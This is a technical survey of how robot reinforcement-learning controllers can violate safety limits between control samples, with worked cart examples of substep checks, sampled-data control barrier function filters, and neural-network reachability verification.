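A budget of 0.5 metres would therefore permit this motion, although it sounds like a limit on how far the cart may go. To limit the worst value of the run, the program has to carry the minimum of h from step to step, because adding up each step's worst value does not limit it.

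The first two totals also depend on the length of the control step. If the cart moved the same way but the program counted in steps of 0.02 seconds, each excursion would overlap eight steps, and the first total would rise from 50 to 400. The other two totals would stay the same. By default, mjlab multiplies every reward by the length of the control step, which keeps totals comparable when the step changes. But this also shrinks the penalty for a single brief event, such as a rotor strike, as the step gets shorter, so the designer has to compensate.

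### Contact-force histories

Isaac Lab already includes a substep check for contact forces. Its contact sensor can keep a list of recent forces on each body, adding the newest to the front at each update (*Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor*). If the program updates the sensor at every physics substep, the list contains the forces from inside the control step.

The termination and reward functions still run only once per control step, but some of them read the whole list. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, the function *illegal_contact* finds the largest force in the list for each body and ends the episode if any of these exceeds a threshold. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* has two penalties that use the list: one counts the bodies whose largest force exceeds the threshold, and the other adds up the amounts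 by which these forces exceed it. These penalties correspond to the first two rows of the table above.

The functions for joint angles, joint speeds, body height and tilt read only the current state, so they do not detect a knee that bends past its limit and comes back within one control step. A designer would have to write separate code to record these quantities at each substep.

The list must also be the right length. For collisions that the contact sensor misses, mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* recommends a history as long as the number of substeps. If the designer sets the length to zero, the functions still work, but the "history" contains only the latest force. The example in Isaac Lab's *Contact Sensor* keeps six readings with a physics step of 5 milliseconds. On a robot with four substeps per control step, two of the six would come from the previous control step, so a force peak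 in either of them would be penalized twice.

The contact sensor's list may not fill at every substep. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.sensor_base*, from a 2026 version, says that sensors by default calculate a reading only when code accesses it. Unless the contact sensor overrides this, the list could gain only one entry per control step. Comparing the list with forces logged at every substep would show whether it misses any.

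mjlab can also evaluate logged statistics at every substep and average them over the control step. If the statistic is 1 when h is negative and 0 otherwise, the average is the fraction of the step spent in violation. This option does not affect the reward, but it would show how much the sampled cost misses as training proceeds.

### Choosing actions by the worst value along the way

Feng and colleagues use substep checks in a different place, the choice of action. Their method, described earlier, chooses between the highest and lowest setting of each control by comparing V, the learned estimate of the smallest safety margin still to come, at the next sample. The policy learns to imitate these choices. To cover the interval between samples, they add a check inside the step:

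1. Set one control to its highest value and leave the others at their middle values.
2. Simulate the control step in short substeps and find the smallest h among the intermediate states.
3. Evaluate V at the next sample.
4. Take the smaller of the two numbers and call it J.
5. Repeat with the lowest value of the control and choose the setting with the larger J.

In symbols, J = min(smallest h during the step, V at the next sample).

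Suppose the cart's track has a hazard 10 centimetres wide, centred at 0.5 metres, so h = |x − 0.5| − 0.05. The cart is at 0.32 metres and moving right at 1 metre per second. It can accelerate or brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the control step lasts 0.2 seconds.

If the cart accelerates, it is at 0.62 metres at the next sample, with a margin of 7 centimetres, and is moving away from the hazard. If it brakes, it stops at 0.42 metres with a margin of 3 centimetres. Comparing V alone favours accelerating, but with four substeps the program computes that the accelerating cart is at 0.526 metres after 0.15 seconds, where h = −0.024. J is then −0.024 for accelerating and 0.03 for braking, so the rule selects braking.

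Once the cart is past the hazard, the same rule can fail to distinguish between the two actions. Suppose the cart is at 0.6 metres, still moving right at 1 metre per second, and the simulator uses Euler's method. Its position after the first substep depends only on its present position and velocity, so it reaches 0.65 metres whichever action it takes. The margin there is 0.10 metres and every later margin is larger, so J is 0.10 for both actions.

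The original rule chooses the lowest setting when the comparison gives zero, so the cart would brake beside the hazard for no reason. Feng and colleagues report that such ties cover substantial regions of the state space, so the policy would learn an arbitrary preference for the lowest setting there.

Their remedy is to compare V at the next sample whenever the two values of J are exactly equal. Braking leaves the cart at rest with a margin of 17.5 centimetres and accelerating takes it to a margin of 32.5 centimetres, so the cart now accelerates. The method assumes the worst-case disturbance, so a tie between disturbance settings goes to the one with the smaller V. The tie-break ignores the intermediate states, but this does not harm the cart, because none of them has a smaller margin than the one the two actions share.

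Feng and colleagues describe this rule for choosing actions and do not compare training with and without it. If the training targets for V include h only at the samples, V can still be too high in states from which the cart will cross a hazard later. The natural correction is to include the substeps in those targets too:

V(s) = min(h(s), smallest h during the step, V at the next sample).

This carries the worst value through the whole run, which a sum of step costs cannot do.

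### The accumulated violation as an extra state

Trajectory planners have another way to count violations inside a step. Elango and colleagues use a method whose roots go back to the 1960s. They add a variable y to the state of the system and let it grow at a rate equal to the squared violation:

dy/dt = max(0, −h)².

They then require y to have the same value at the end of the motion as at the start. Because y's rate of change is never negative, y can end at its starting value only if the violation is zero throughout, except at isolated instants that do not affect the integral. This single condition at the end replaces a constraint at every instant. On the path t − t², y rises from 0 to 1/30, so the planner must reject that path even though both endpoints are safe.

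Squaring the violation makes the rate change smoothly at the boundary of the safe set, which is necessary because the planner improves the motion by following slopes. But squaring also makes the slope zero wherever the motion is safe. Many optimisation methods rely on a condition called a *constraint qualification*, which fails if the constraint's slope is zero at the solution. Elango and colleagues analyse this problem and derive a limit on how much violation can remain.

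In practice a planner can avoid it by allowing y to grow by a small tolerance ε. The cart shows how much violation this permits. If it turns round a distance p beyond the line while accelerating back at 2 metres per second squared, the growth in y is

(16/15) p^(5/2).

With ε = 10⁻⁴ in metres and seconds, the cart can still go 2.4 centimetres over the line. Making ε 100 times smaller, at 10⁻⁶, reduces this only about sixfold, to 3.9 millimetres. The planner also calculates y by numerical integration, which can add further error.

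Nobody appears to have used this condition to train a reinforcement learning policy yet. Elango and colleagues list earlier applications to rocket landing, aircraft landing, and predictive control for avoiding obstacles. A training environment could calculate y at the physics substeps and use its growth as a step cost. The condition would then resemble the "total cost with certainty" constraint in the earlier table, with its limit set to zero.

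A planner can adjust one motion until y stops growing, whereas a trial-and-error learner will usually violate the limit many times first. If the designer allows a budget above zero, the policy also needs y as an input, because the best action may depend on whether the policy has used up the budget.

### Testing the path between checks

Even substep checks can miss a narrow hazard. A drone moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in a 5-millisecond substep, so checking only its position at each substep misses a cable 1 centimetre thick on four crossings in five. A *swept* collision test checks the whole line between successive positions.

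For a point moving from p to q and a round obstacle with centre c and radius r, the test first calculates how far along the line the closest approach occurs:

s = (c − p)·(q − p) / |q − p|².

The program sets s to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. The closest point is then p + s(q − p), and h is the distance from that point to c, minus r. For the drone and the two round posts in the earlier example, the test finds the correct depths. If the obstacle also moves, the program can apply the test to the drone's position relative to the obstacle.

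A swept test over a whole control step would miss the braking cart, because its two sampled positions are the same and the line between them is a single point. Over a time δ, a path departs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most Mδ²/8, by the same reasoning as for the earlier acceleration bound. Swept tests therefore work best between substeps, with the obstacle enlarged by this amount. Different points on a rotating body, such as a robot arm link, move along different lines, so the test needs a larger allowance or a more complex shape.

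Substeps are unnecessary for the cart because its path has a simple formula. If the cart turns round during the step, which happens when −v/u lies between 0 and T, its farthest position is x − v²/(2u). For the braking cart this is 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 metres, and the program can evaluate h there directly.

### Checks at random times

When h takes a lot of computation, the program can check it at one randomly chosen instant in each control step. If the penalty is T when the state is unsafe and zero otherwise, the average penalty equals the time in violation. The braking cart is over the line for 71% of its 0.2-second step, so the check has a 71% chance of giving a penalty of 0.2, and the average is the correct 0.14. A penalty of T times the depth at that instant averages to the integrated depth.

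A random check makes the training signal noisier. It also cannot replace the "any" or "worst" cost, because 99 out of 100 checks will miss a violation that takes up 1% of the step.

The designer can instead randomise the length of the control step. As shown earlier, this makes training favour policies that stop the cart swinging. It also works on a real machine without extra sensors. But the policy has to act well with unpredictable timing, and some of its steps will be longer than usual.

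Patel and Siegelmann (2025), in *Overcoming Slow Decision Frequencies in Continuous Control*, tested trained policies with randomly timed observations. After each decision, a policy had to wait a random number of the environment's basic time steps, from 1 to 16, for its next observation. In all their tasks except balancing a double pendulum, performance under random timing correlated strongly with average performance over a range of fixed intervals. The tests measured reward, so they do not show whether the policies were safe between observations.

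### Estimating the intermediate states with a learned model

Patel and Siegelmann also propose a training method that scores actions inside a decision interval. In *Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, the policy reads one state and outputs a sequence of up to 16 actions, which it carries out before reading the next state. A single score for the whole sequence would make it hard to tell which action helped. Scoring each action requires the state in which the policy takes it, and recorded states no longer provide this once the policy changes its first action.

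The method therefore trains three networks in parallel: a model, a critic and a policy. The model predicts the state one basic time step ahead. The critic estimates the long-run value of each single action and learns only from real transitions recorded at the basic time step. To improve the policy, the program has it generate a new sequence of actions from a recorded state, and uses the model to estimate the state before each action. The critic scores each action in its estimated state, and the program adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the scores. After training, the policy runs without the model or the critic.

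Patel and Siegelmann compared this method with SAC, a standard algorithm, on 11 control tasks. Their main measure averages performance over different decision rates. The method scored 0.46 on a simulated humanoid and 0.57 on a hopping robot, while the best version of SAC scored 0.18 and 0.26. With long sequences, the method had difficulty with a two-legged walker and the double pendulum. Patel and Siegelmann tentatively attribute this to larger errors in the model.

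The aim was good performance at low decision rates, but a designer could train a second critic on the safety cost and use it in the same way. That critic would still need real data from inside the decision interval during training. The model might also smooth over the events that matter, because it is trained to minimise squared prediction error. If a brief contact occurs in only some similar situations, the model tends to predict an average of contact and no contact.

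### What substep checks can still miss

Checking the state at every physics substep can still miss an oscillation that repeats in time with the substeps. Suppose the control step lasts 1 second and a spring makes the cart oscillate twice per second. Under a held acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the cart moves out by 2.5 centimetres and back in each half of the step, so a check at the midpoint always finds it back at zero and at rest. Checks every quarter of a second would reveal this motion, but would miss an oscillation at four cycles per second. If the simulator treats a flexible part as rigid, checking more often will not reveal the part's vibrations.

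Force readings have a similar limit. A simulator that reports the average force over a 5-millisecond substep would give at most 400 newtons for the harder landing, whose true peak is 3,160. Shorter substeps would help, but they would slow the whole simulation, not just the safety checks.

Evaluating h takes little computation when it only compares a joint angle with a limit, but more when it measures distances between detailed shapes. A program that trains 4,000 simulated robots at once, with 20 substeps per control step, has to evaluate h 80,000 times per control step instead of 4,000. The designer can reduce the computation by using simplified shapes, or by running the detailed test only when a quick one finds an obstacle nearby.

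Real hardware may not provide measurements between control steps. This matters less if all training takes place in simulation, because the finished policy does not need the safety cost to act. If training continues on the robot, the cost can include only what the sensors record. With fast readings from the motor electronics, the policy can learn to stay within joint limits between its decisions, but it gets no penalty for an event that only a camera could detect if the event happens between two frames.

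## How much margin makes a check at the samples sufficient?

Counting violations inside each step during training discourages them, but the trained policy can still choose a dangerous action in a state it rarely encountered. A designer who has a model of the machine can add a check that runs at every sample, before the controller applies the action. To be sufficient, the check must keep the machine far enough from the unsafe set that it cannot get there before the next sample. This distance is called the *margin*.

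### Barrier functions and safety filters

The safety function 1 − x from the earlier sections makes a poor check for the cart, because a fast cart just short of the 1-metre line is about to cross it whatever the controller does. Suppose the cart can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. Moving towards the line at speed v, it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a better safety function is

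h = 1 − x − v²/4.

This is at least zero exactly when full braking would stop the cart in time. (If the cart is moving away from the line, the last term is left out.)

A safety function is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, at least one available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some fixed α > 0. The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right-hand side. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it is zero. If a controller satisfies it at every instant, h shrinks no faster than e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

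A *safety filter* uses this condition to correct a policy. If the policy proposes an action that satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest action that does satisfy it. For the cart,

dh/dt = −v − vu/2,

so the condition sets an upper limit on the acceleration u. For most robot models the rate of change of h is likewise linear in the action, which makes finding the closest action a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

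### Two ways the condition fails between samples

The guarantee above assumes that the filter acts continuously. Suppose instead that it acts every 0.2 seconds and uses α = 10. The cart is 35 centimetres from the line, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, so h = 0.10. The condition is then −1 − u/2 ≥ −1, which permits any u up to zero. If the policy commands acceleration, the filter makes the cart coast. After 0.2 seconds, the cart is 15 centimetres from the line but needs 25 to stop, so even with full braking it will overshoot the line by 10 centimetres.

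The action satisfied the condition when the filter chose it. In continuous time, the permitted rate would have shrunk as h fell, but the held action kept h falling at the original rate. This failure does not occur if α is at most 1/T, because a steady fall at the rate αh then reaches zero no earlier than the next sample.

Curvature can still cause a violation. If α = 5, which is exactly 1/T, and the cart is 55 centimetres from the line and moving at 1 metre per second, then h = 0.30 and the condition permits an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. As the cart speeds up, its stopping distance grows at an increasing rate, so h falls faster than it did at the start of the step. At the next sample the cart is 33 centimetres from the line but needs 36 centimetres to stop.

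### A condition that covers the whole step

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derived a condition that allows for this curvature. They define safe states as those with h ≤ 0, so the signs here are reversed. Let η be a bound on how strongly h can curve downwards during the step, so that

d²h/dt² ≥ −η

in every state that the machine can reach before the next sample, with any permitted action. If h never curves downwards, η is zero. At each sample, the action must satisfy

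dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + (T/2)η, with γ between 0 and 1.

The first term is the ordinary barrier condition with α = γ/T. The second makes the limit stricter, to allow for the curvature.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h₀ be the value of h at the sample, and let τ be the time since then, up to T. Because the curvature is at least −η,

h(τ) ≥ h₀ + (dh/dt)τ − ητ²/2,

where dh/dt is the rate at the sample. Substituting the smallest rate that the condition permits gives

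h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h₀ + (η/2)τ(T − τ).

If h₀ is at least zero, neither term on the right is negative for τ between 0 and T. So h stays at least zero throughout the step, including at the next sample, and the same argument then applies to the next step.

For the cart, the second derivative of h is −u(1 + u/2), which is lowest at full acceleration, so η = 4. With γ = 1 and T = 0.2, the condition limits the cart in the last example to an acceleration of 0.2 instead of 1. This makes h about 0.076 at the next sample instead of −0.03.

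The margin is the value of h at which the right-hand side of the condition reaches zero, so that h may no longer fall:

margin = ηT²/(2γ).

With γ = 1 this is ηT²/2, four times the excursion bound MT²/8 for an interval whose endpoints are both known to be safe. The lowest point in such an interval is at most T/2 from a safe sample. Here only the first sample is known, so the curvature can act for the whole step, which is twice as long, and its effect grows with the square of the time.

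The condition can also be impossible to satisfy. In the cart example, the margin is 8 centimetres and h has just fallen to 7.6. Full braking holds h constant but cannot raise it, so no action satisfies the condition at this sample. The cart is still safe if it brakes fully, so a filter needs a fallback action of this kind for when no action passes the check.

Breeden and colleagues give a requirement that rules such situations out. When the state is on the boundary, some action must always be able to raise h at a rate of at least m, and a similar condition must hold further inside. A suitable action then exists at every sample for small enough T, which must in particular be no more than 2m/M, where M is the largest possible downward curvature. The cart has m = 0, so it does not meet this requirement at any sampling rate.

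### How much room the margin takes

Breeden and colleagues compared their condition with earlier ones on a simulated vehicle that drives at up to 5 units of length per second and turns at up to 0.25 radians per second. The vehicle has to stay outside a circle of radius 10. The table gives the smallest margin each method can achieve with its best parameters.

| Control step | Older bound | Linear bound | Second-order bound |
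|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | about 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 s | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The older bound comes from work by Shaw Cortez and colleagues on robotic grasping. Its estimate of how far the state can move between samples grows exponentially with T, which explains the absurd first entry. The linear bound instead uses the state's top speed multiplied by T.

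Both methods ensure that dh/dt ≥ −αh throughout the step, which is more than safety requires. The second-order bound ensures only that h never falls below zero, so its margin shrinks a hundredfold when the step is ten times shorter, while the linear margin shrinks tenfold.

The difference in margin determined whether the vehicle could complete its task. With three of the seven versions tested, including the older bound, it turned away from its target. In another test, it had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide. A margin of about 0.5 on each side would close the corridor completely, while a margin of 0.013 on each side leaves about 0.27 units. Only the second-order condition let the vehicle through. With the best of the other methods, which recalculated its margin at every sample, the vehicle stopped.

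Results were similar for a simulated spacecraft that had to turn without pointing an instrument at the Sun. At T = 0.1, the margins were 9.8 for the older bound, 2.0 for the linear one and 0.013 for the second-order one. Margins that hold for all safe states would be infinite if the spacecraft could rotate at any speed, so Breeden and colleagues limited its rotation speed.

### Checking the predicted next sample

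The braking-distance function is easy to find for a cart but not for most robots. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoid derivatives of h altogether. Their filter uses a model to predict h at the next sample and requires

next h ≥ (1 − γ)h + δ,

where δ is a margin. The condition works directly with a position limit such as h = 1 − x, because the action affects the next position even though it has no immediate effect on dh/dt.

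Without δ, this is a standard condition for discrete-time systems, and the cart can satisfy it while crossing the line in every second step. Let γ = 1 and T = 0.2, and suppose the policy always commands an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared towards the line. The cart starts exactly on the line, moving over it at 0.5 metres per second. To bring the cart back to the line by the next sample, the filter brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The cart goes 2.5 centimetres over the line and returns to it with a velocity of −0.5 metres per second. The policy's action would now bring the cart back to the line at the following sample, so the filter permits it, and the cycle repeats. The filter therefore produces the same perpetual swing that appeared earlier as the optimum of a reward function.

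Tan and colleagues prove that the margin δ prevents such violations if it is at least T times a bound on the rate of change of h. Since h can rise by at most this amount between any instant of the step and the next sample, if h is at least δ at that sample, it was at least zero throughout the step. For the swinging cart, whose top speed is 0.5 metres per second, δ would be 10 centimetres.

This is more than necessary. If the model's prediction is exact, the filter has both endpoints of the step, so the smaller bound MT²/8 applies. For the swing, this bound is 2.5 centimetres, which is exactly how far the cart goes past the line.

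One of the paper's simulations supports the smaller bound. A system identical to the cart approached a limit at 2 units per second, with T = 0.1 and a maximum acceleration of 10. The system stayed safe with δ = 0.01, although the theorem guarantees safety only when δ is at least 0.2. The acceleration bound requires only 0.0125, so the margin used was almost large enough.

The prediction must reflect the effect of the action u. Euler's method fails because its prediction of the cart's next position does not depend on u. Tan and colleagues show that a higher-order integration method solves this. They also suggest simulating many different actions in parallel and choosing the closest safe one. Any error in the predicted h must be added to δ.

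A check that predicts only one step ahead can also pass when the brakes are too weak to pass the next check. Suppose the cart is 25 centimetres from the line at 1 metre per second, with γ = 1 and δ = 2.5 centimetres. Coasting passes the check, since the cart will be 5 centimetres from the line at the next sample. To pass the check after that, the cart would have to brake at 8.75 metres per second squared, but its maximum is 5. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. With γ = 0.2, it would start to slow the cart about 1.1 metres from the line.

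Later work extends these conditions. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) adapts the prediction-based condition to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics, and lets the margin vary with time and state. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the worst error within a step for teams of agents whose safety function returns a matrix.

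### Adjusting the controller instead of the check

A designer can also require the chosen action to satisfy the barrier condition in every state the machine could reach within one control step, as in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020). These include states that only other actions would lead to. Including them makes the filter more cautious than necessary but keeps the condition linear in the action. If no action satisfies the condition near the boundary, a backup controller takes over.

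Bahati and colleagues change the controller itself. They first prove that if an ordinary barrier controller acts only at samples, the violation can be made as small as desired by sampling fast enough. To remove it completely, they add a term to the action that pushes h upwards:

new action = original action + (1/ε) × (sensitivity of dh/dt to the action).

A smaller ε gives a stronger push. For the cart with the braking-distance function, the sensitivity is −v/2, so the extra term is a braking force proportional to speed. Both are zero when the cart is at rest, but the theorem requires the sensitivity to stay above some minimum everywhere on the boundary.

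Bahati and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to keep its distance from the car in front. When the car started on the boundary of the safe set, the original controller violated the distance limit at every sampling rate they show. With the added term, the car stayed within the limit if the sampling was fast enough.

The sampling rate that Bahati and colleagues' theorem requires depends on how steeply the original controller's action changes with the state. This could be a problem for neural networks, whose output can change sharply between nearby states. Breeden and colleagues' condition doesn't depend on this steepness, because it tests the particular action that the machine is about to hold. Bahati and colleagues also note that the constants in their formula are hard to find in practice.

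### A learned policy with a built-in filter

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* combines a barrier filter with a neural network policy. Instead of asking the designer for a barrier function, the method learns how to escape from danger. It works in two phases:

1. The designer finds a small region around a steady state, such as hovering, where a simple controller is provably safe. Reinforcement learning then trains a *backup policy* to reach this region quickly without leaving the safe set.
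2. A second policy learns the actual task. At each sample, a filter simulates the backup policy from the present state and changes the task policy's action as little as possible so that a safe escape remains available.

The filter is part of the network during training, so the task policy learns to work with it. In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. The drone trained with the filter had no recorded violation in 10,000 runs, but the same policy was never safe when the filter was removed. When the filter was added only after training, the drone was always safe but followed the loop 41–45% less accurately.

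The guarantee extends to all times only if the control rate is high enough, and the theorem gives no minimum rate. The tests used 20 decisions a second for a ground vehicle and 50 for the drone. The filter's constraints are ordinary barrier inequalities, with no extra term for curvature like (T/2)η. In both tests α is well below 1/T, which rules out the coasting cart's failure but not the one caused by curvature.

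The same gap affects the guarantee at the samples. The proof relies on a result for controllers that satisfy the barrier inequalities at every instant. As the cart examples show, an action that satisfies such an inequality at one sample can lead to an unsafe state at the next.

The drone's thrust is at most four times its weight, so its vertical acceleration is at most about 49 metres per second squared, even when it is upside down and thrust adds to gravity. With T = 0.02 seconds, it can rise no more than 2.5 millimetres above the ceiling between two safe samples. This hardly matters for a drone under a ceiling, but the paper counts violations of similar size. It records one competing policy as unsafe in 0.1% of runs, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres.

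The filter also checks the simulated escape only at a finite number of instants, 0.02 seconds apart for the drone. A margin for the real motion would also have to cover the simulated motion between those instants.

### Fast tracking loops

*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* relies on each drone's fast inner controller to extend safety from the decision steps to the time between them. The drone's policy gives this controller a new target position, or *waypoint*, ten times a second.

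The proof assumes that the drone is never more than a distance ε from its waypoint. If h changes by at most L for each metre the drone moves, requiring

h ≥ Lε

at the waypoint ensures that h is at least zero wherever the drone actually is. The waypoint stays fixed during each control step, so checking it once covers the whole step.

This proof is short because most of what it must show is already contained in the assumption that the drone stays within ε of its waypoint. The waypoint is fixed between decisions, so all of the drone's motion relative to it counts as tracking error. The assumption must also hold when the waypoint jumps to its next position. The drone cannot jump with it, so at that instant it must be within ε of both the old and the new waypoint, which can therefore be at most 2ε apart. A drone travelling at 0.5 metres per second needs waypoints 5 centimetres apart on average,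 so ε must be at least 2.5 centimetres, however good the inner controller is.

In the hardware experiments, the mean tracking error stayed below 5.8 centimetres, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error, which the paper doesn't report. In the simulation used for training, drones count as colliding when their centres are less than 18 centimetres apart. Even if the largest error were only 5.8 centimetres, allowing for it in just one drone would raise the required distance to 23.8 centimetres, but the real drones were spaced 20 centimetres apart around the payload. The successful flights are therefore evidence that the system works, but the theorem does not explain why they were safe.

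The proof also treats the surroundings as fixed during each step. A drone's safety depends on the positions of its neighbours, the payload and any obstacles, and in one experiment the obstacles were another team of drones. If another drone approaches at 0.5 metres per second, it comes 5 centimetres closer during a control step, and the margin would have to include this distance too.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the policy always keeps the waypoints within the stricter limit, which training does not ensure. In a simulated test with five drones and no added disturbances, 76.2% of the drones satisfied all the safety constraints throughout the run.

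If the target moved smoothly along the planned path during each step instead of jumping, the fast inner controller could follow it closely and ε could be much smaller. The path itself would then need a margin of MT²/8, but this is only 2.5 millimetres with a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and ten decisions a second.

### What the guarantees require

All these margins depend on a model. If the model predicts that the cart will brake at 5 metres per second squared but the motor delivers 10% less, the cart will be 1 centimetre closer to the line than expected after 0.2 seconds. The designer has to add such errors to the margin. The policy can be learned by ordinary trial and error without a model of the machine, but the filter needs one.

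Bounds on derivatives can be harder to obtain than the model. For the vibrating robot part considered earlier, with an acceleration of almost 1,000 metres per second squared, the second-order margin at 50 decisions a second is about 20 centimetres, although the part moves only 1 centimetre either way. It is better to leave the vibration out of the curvature bound and add 1 centimetre to the margin. Collisions also need their own term. If an impact suddenly changes the rate of h by J just after a sample, the change can last for almost the whole step, so the margin grows by JT. For a change of 2 metres per second and a step of 0.02 seconds, this is 4 centimetres.

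Even with perfect information, the margin reduces the space a robot can use. With a curvature bound of 10 metres per second squared and γ = 1, the second-order margin is 2 millimetres for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, but 2.2 centimetres for an arm that makes 15. That arm could not place an object 1 centimetre from a surface it must not touch, however well its policy is trained. A filter that predicts the next sample exactly would need a margin of only 5.6 millimetres, which would make the task possible.

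## Can a trained controller be proved safe at every instant?

A safety filter checks each action while the machine is running. An engineer can also analyse the trained controller beforehand and try to prove that no starting state in a given range leads to an unsafe state. Simulation cannot prove this, because it follows one starting state at a time and there are infinitely many. Verification tools therefore calculate with sets of states.

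### End sets and tubes

For each control step, a verification tool makes two calculations:

1. From the set of possible states at the sample, it finds a set that contains every action the network could choose.
2. It then finds a set that contains every state the machine could reach while holding one of those actions.

The second calculation can cover either the end of the step or the whole step. The *end set* contains every possible state at the next sample, and the tool needs it to start the next round. The *reachable tube* contains the possible states at every instant of the step, and proving continuous-time safety requires it.

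The cart shows how different they can be. Let T = 1 second and let the policy be u = −2(x + v), the rule that produced the perpetual swing. The cart starts within 0.01 metres of zero, with a velocity between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. As before, the policy brings the cart to exactly zero at the next sample. During the step, the position is

x(t) = (1 − t)(x + (x + v)t).

The cart that starts at x = 0.01 and v = 1.1 travels farthest, reaching about 0.28 metres. Every state in the end set has position zero, while the tube covers positions from −0.01 to 0.28 metres. If positions beyond 0.1 metres are unsafe, the end set is 10 centimetres from the unsafe region, but every one of these carts goes at least 11 centimetres into it.

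If the limit is 0.3 metres instead, the tube proves that the first step is safe. After that step the cart is at zero with a speed between 0.88 and 1.12, and each later step only reverses its velocity. The same sets therefore recur every two steps, and no later tube extends beyond 0.28 metres on either side, which proves that the cart stays safe for all time.

### An algorithm that returns both sets

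*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) calculates end sets and tubes for ACAS Xu, a system that steers drones away from other aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five commands: fly straight, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original controller looks up its choice in more than 2 gigabytes of tables, so engineers trained neural networks of about 3 megabytes to approximate them.

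In the analysis, the drone flies at 700 feet per second and the other aircraft at 600, and coming within 500 feet of each other counts as a collision. If they meet head-on, they close 1,300 feet in one control step. The danger zone is 1,000 feet across, so the other aircraft could pass through it between two samples. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for calculating reachable states only at discrete instants.

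Their algorithm uses *validated simulation* to enclose the motion during an interval. It picks a trial box of states and checks that no trajectory can leave the box during that time. For the first tenth of a second of the cart's motion, the box might cover positions from −0.05 to 0.15 and velocities from 0.6 to 1.2. At these velocities and the permitted accelerations, the cart moves at most 0.12 metres and slows by at most 0.23 metres per second. If it starts in the original set, it stays inside the trial box, so the box is a valid tube for that interval. Numerical integration, with a bound on its error, then gives a smaller box for the end of the interval.

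Clavière and colleagues divide each control step into ten such intervals, because ten small boxes fit a curved path better than one large box. When a set of states could lead to several turn rates, the algorithm follows each one separately. This could multiply the number of sets by five at every step, so the algorithm merges nearby sets with the same turn rate until at most five remain.

The verification divided the possible encounters into 198,764 boxes, and divided a box further when the proof failed. After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, it had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The other 9.7% may include real collisions, or the enclosures may have been too loose to prove safety. About a quarter of the cases in which the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right remained unproved.

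### Why the sets grow

Enclosures are loose mainly because a tool ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose it stores only a separate range for each quantity. For the cart, x + v lies between 0.89 and 1.11, so u lies between −2.22 and −1.78. Combining any x, v and u from their ranges gives a next position anywhere from −0.22 to 0.22 metres, although the true value is always zero. The range grows to ±1.08 metres after two steps and to almost ±5 after three. The calculated tube already reaches 0.35 metres during the first step, so the proof for a limit of 0.3 fails.

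A *Taylor model* keeps the dependencies by writing every quantity as a polynomial in shared variables, plus a small interval for the remaining error. For the cart, let x = 0.01a and v = 1 + 0.1b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The action is then u = −2 − 0.02a − 0.2b, and the next position is

0.01a + 1 + 0.1b + (−2 − 0.02a − 0.2b)/2 = 0.

The terms cancel exactly because this policy is linear, but a neural network needs an approximation. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is its input. A network with n such neurons can split a set into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, which is too many to follow separately. Tools therefore replace each neuron with a simpler function and a bound on the error. For z between −1 and 1, the line 0.25 + 0.5z has an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. The curve 0.25(1 + z)² is never below the neuron's output and at most 0.25 above it, so its error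 band is half as wide.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses such curves. A *polynomial zonotope* is also a polynomial in shared variables, but it represents approximation errors with additional variables rather than a separate interval for each coordinate.

This matters from one step to the next. Suppose the approximation adds an error of up to 0.01 to the cart's acceleration. One step later, the position is uncertain by 0.005 metres and the velocity by 0.01. If a tool treats these two uncertainties as unrelated, the position uncertainty grows to 0.035 metres after another step. If it records that both came from the same error, their effects on the position cancel, leaving only the 0.005 metres added by the new error.

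The table gives Kochdumper and colleagues' calculation times for four systems, alongside times published by the developers of two other tools. The times may have been measured on different hardware, so small differences mean little.

| System | State variables | Polynomial zonotopes | JuliaReach | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle | 3 | 3 s | 93 s | 526 s |
| Sprung mass with a rotor | 4 | 13 s | 2,040 s | 30 s |
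| Car following another car | 6 | 2 s | 1 s | 4 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 7 s | 29 s | failed |

On one of their other test problems, polynomial zonotopes failed and a tool based on Taylor models succeeded in 3 seconds.

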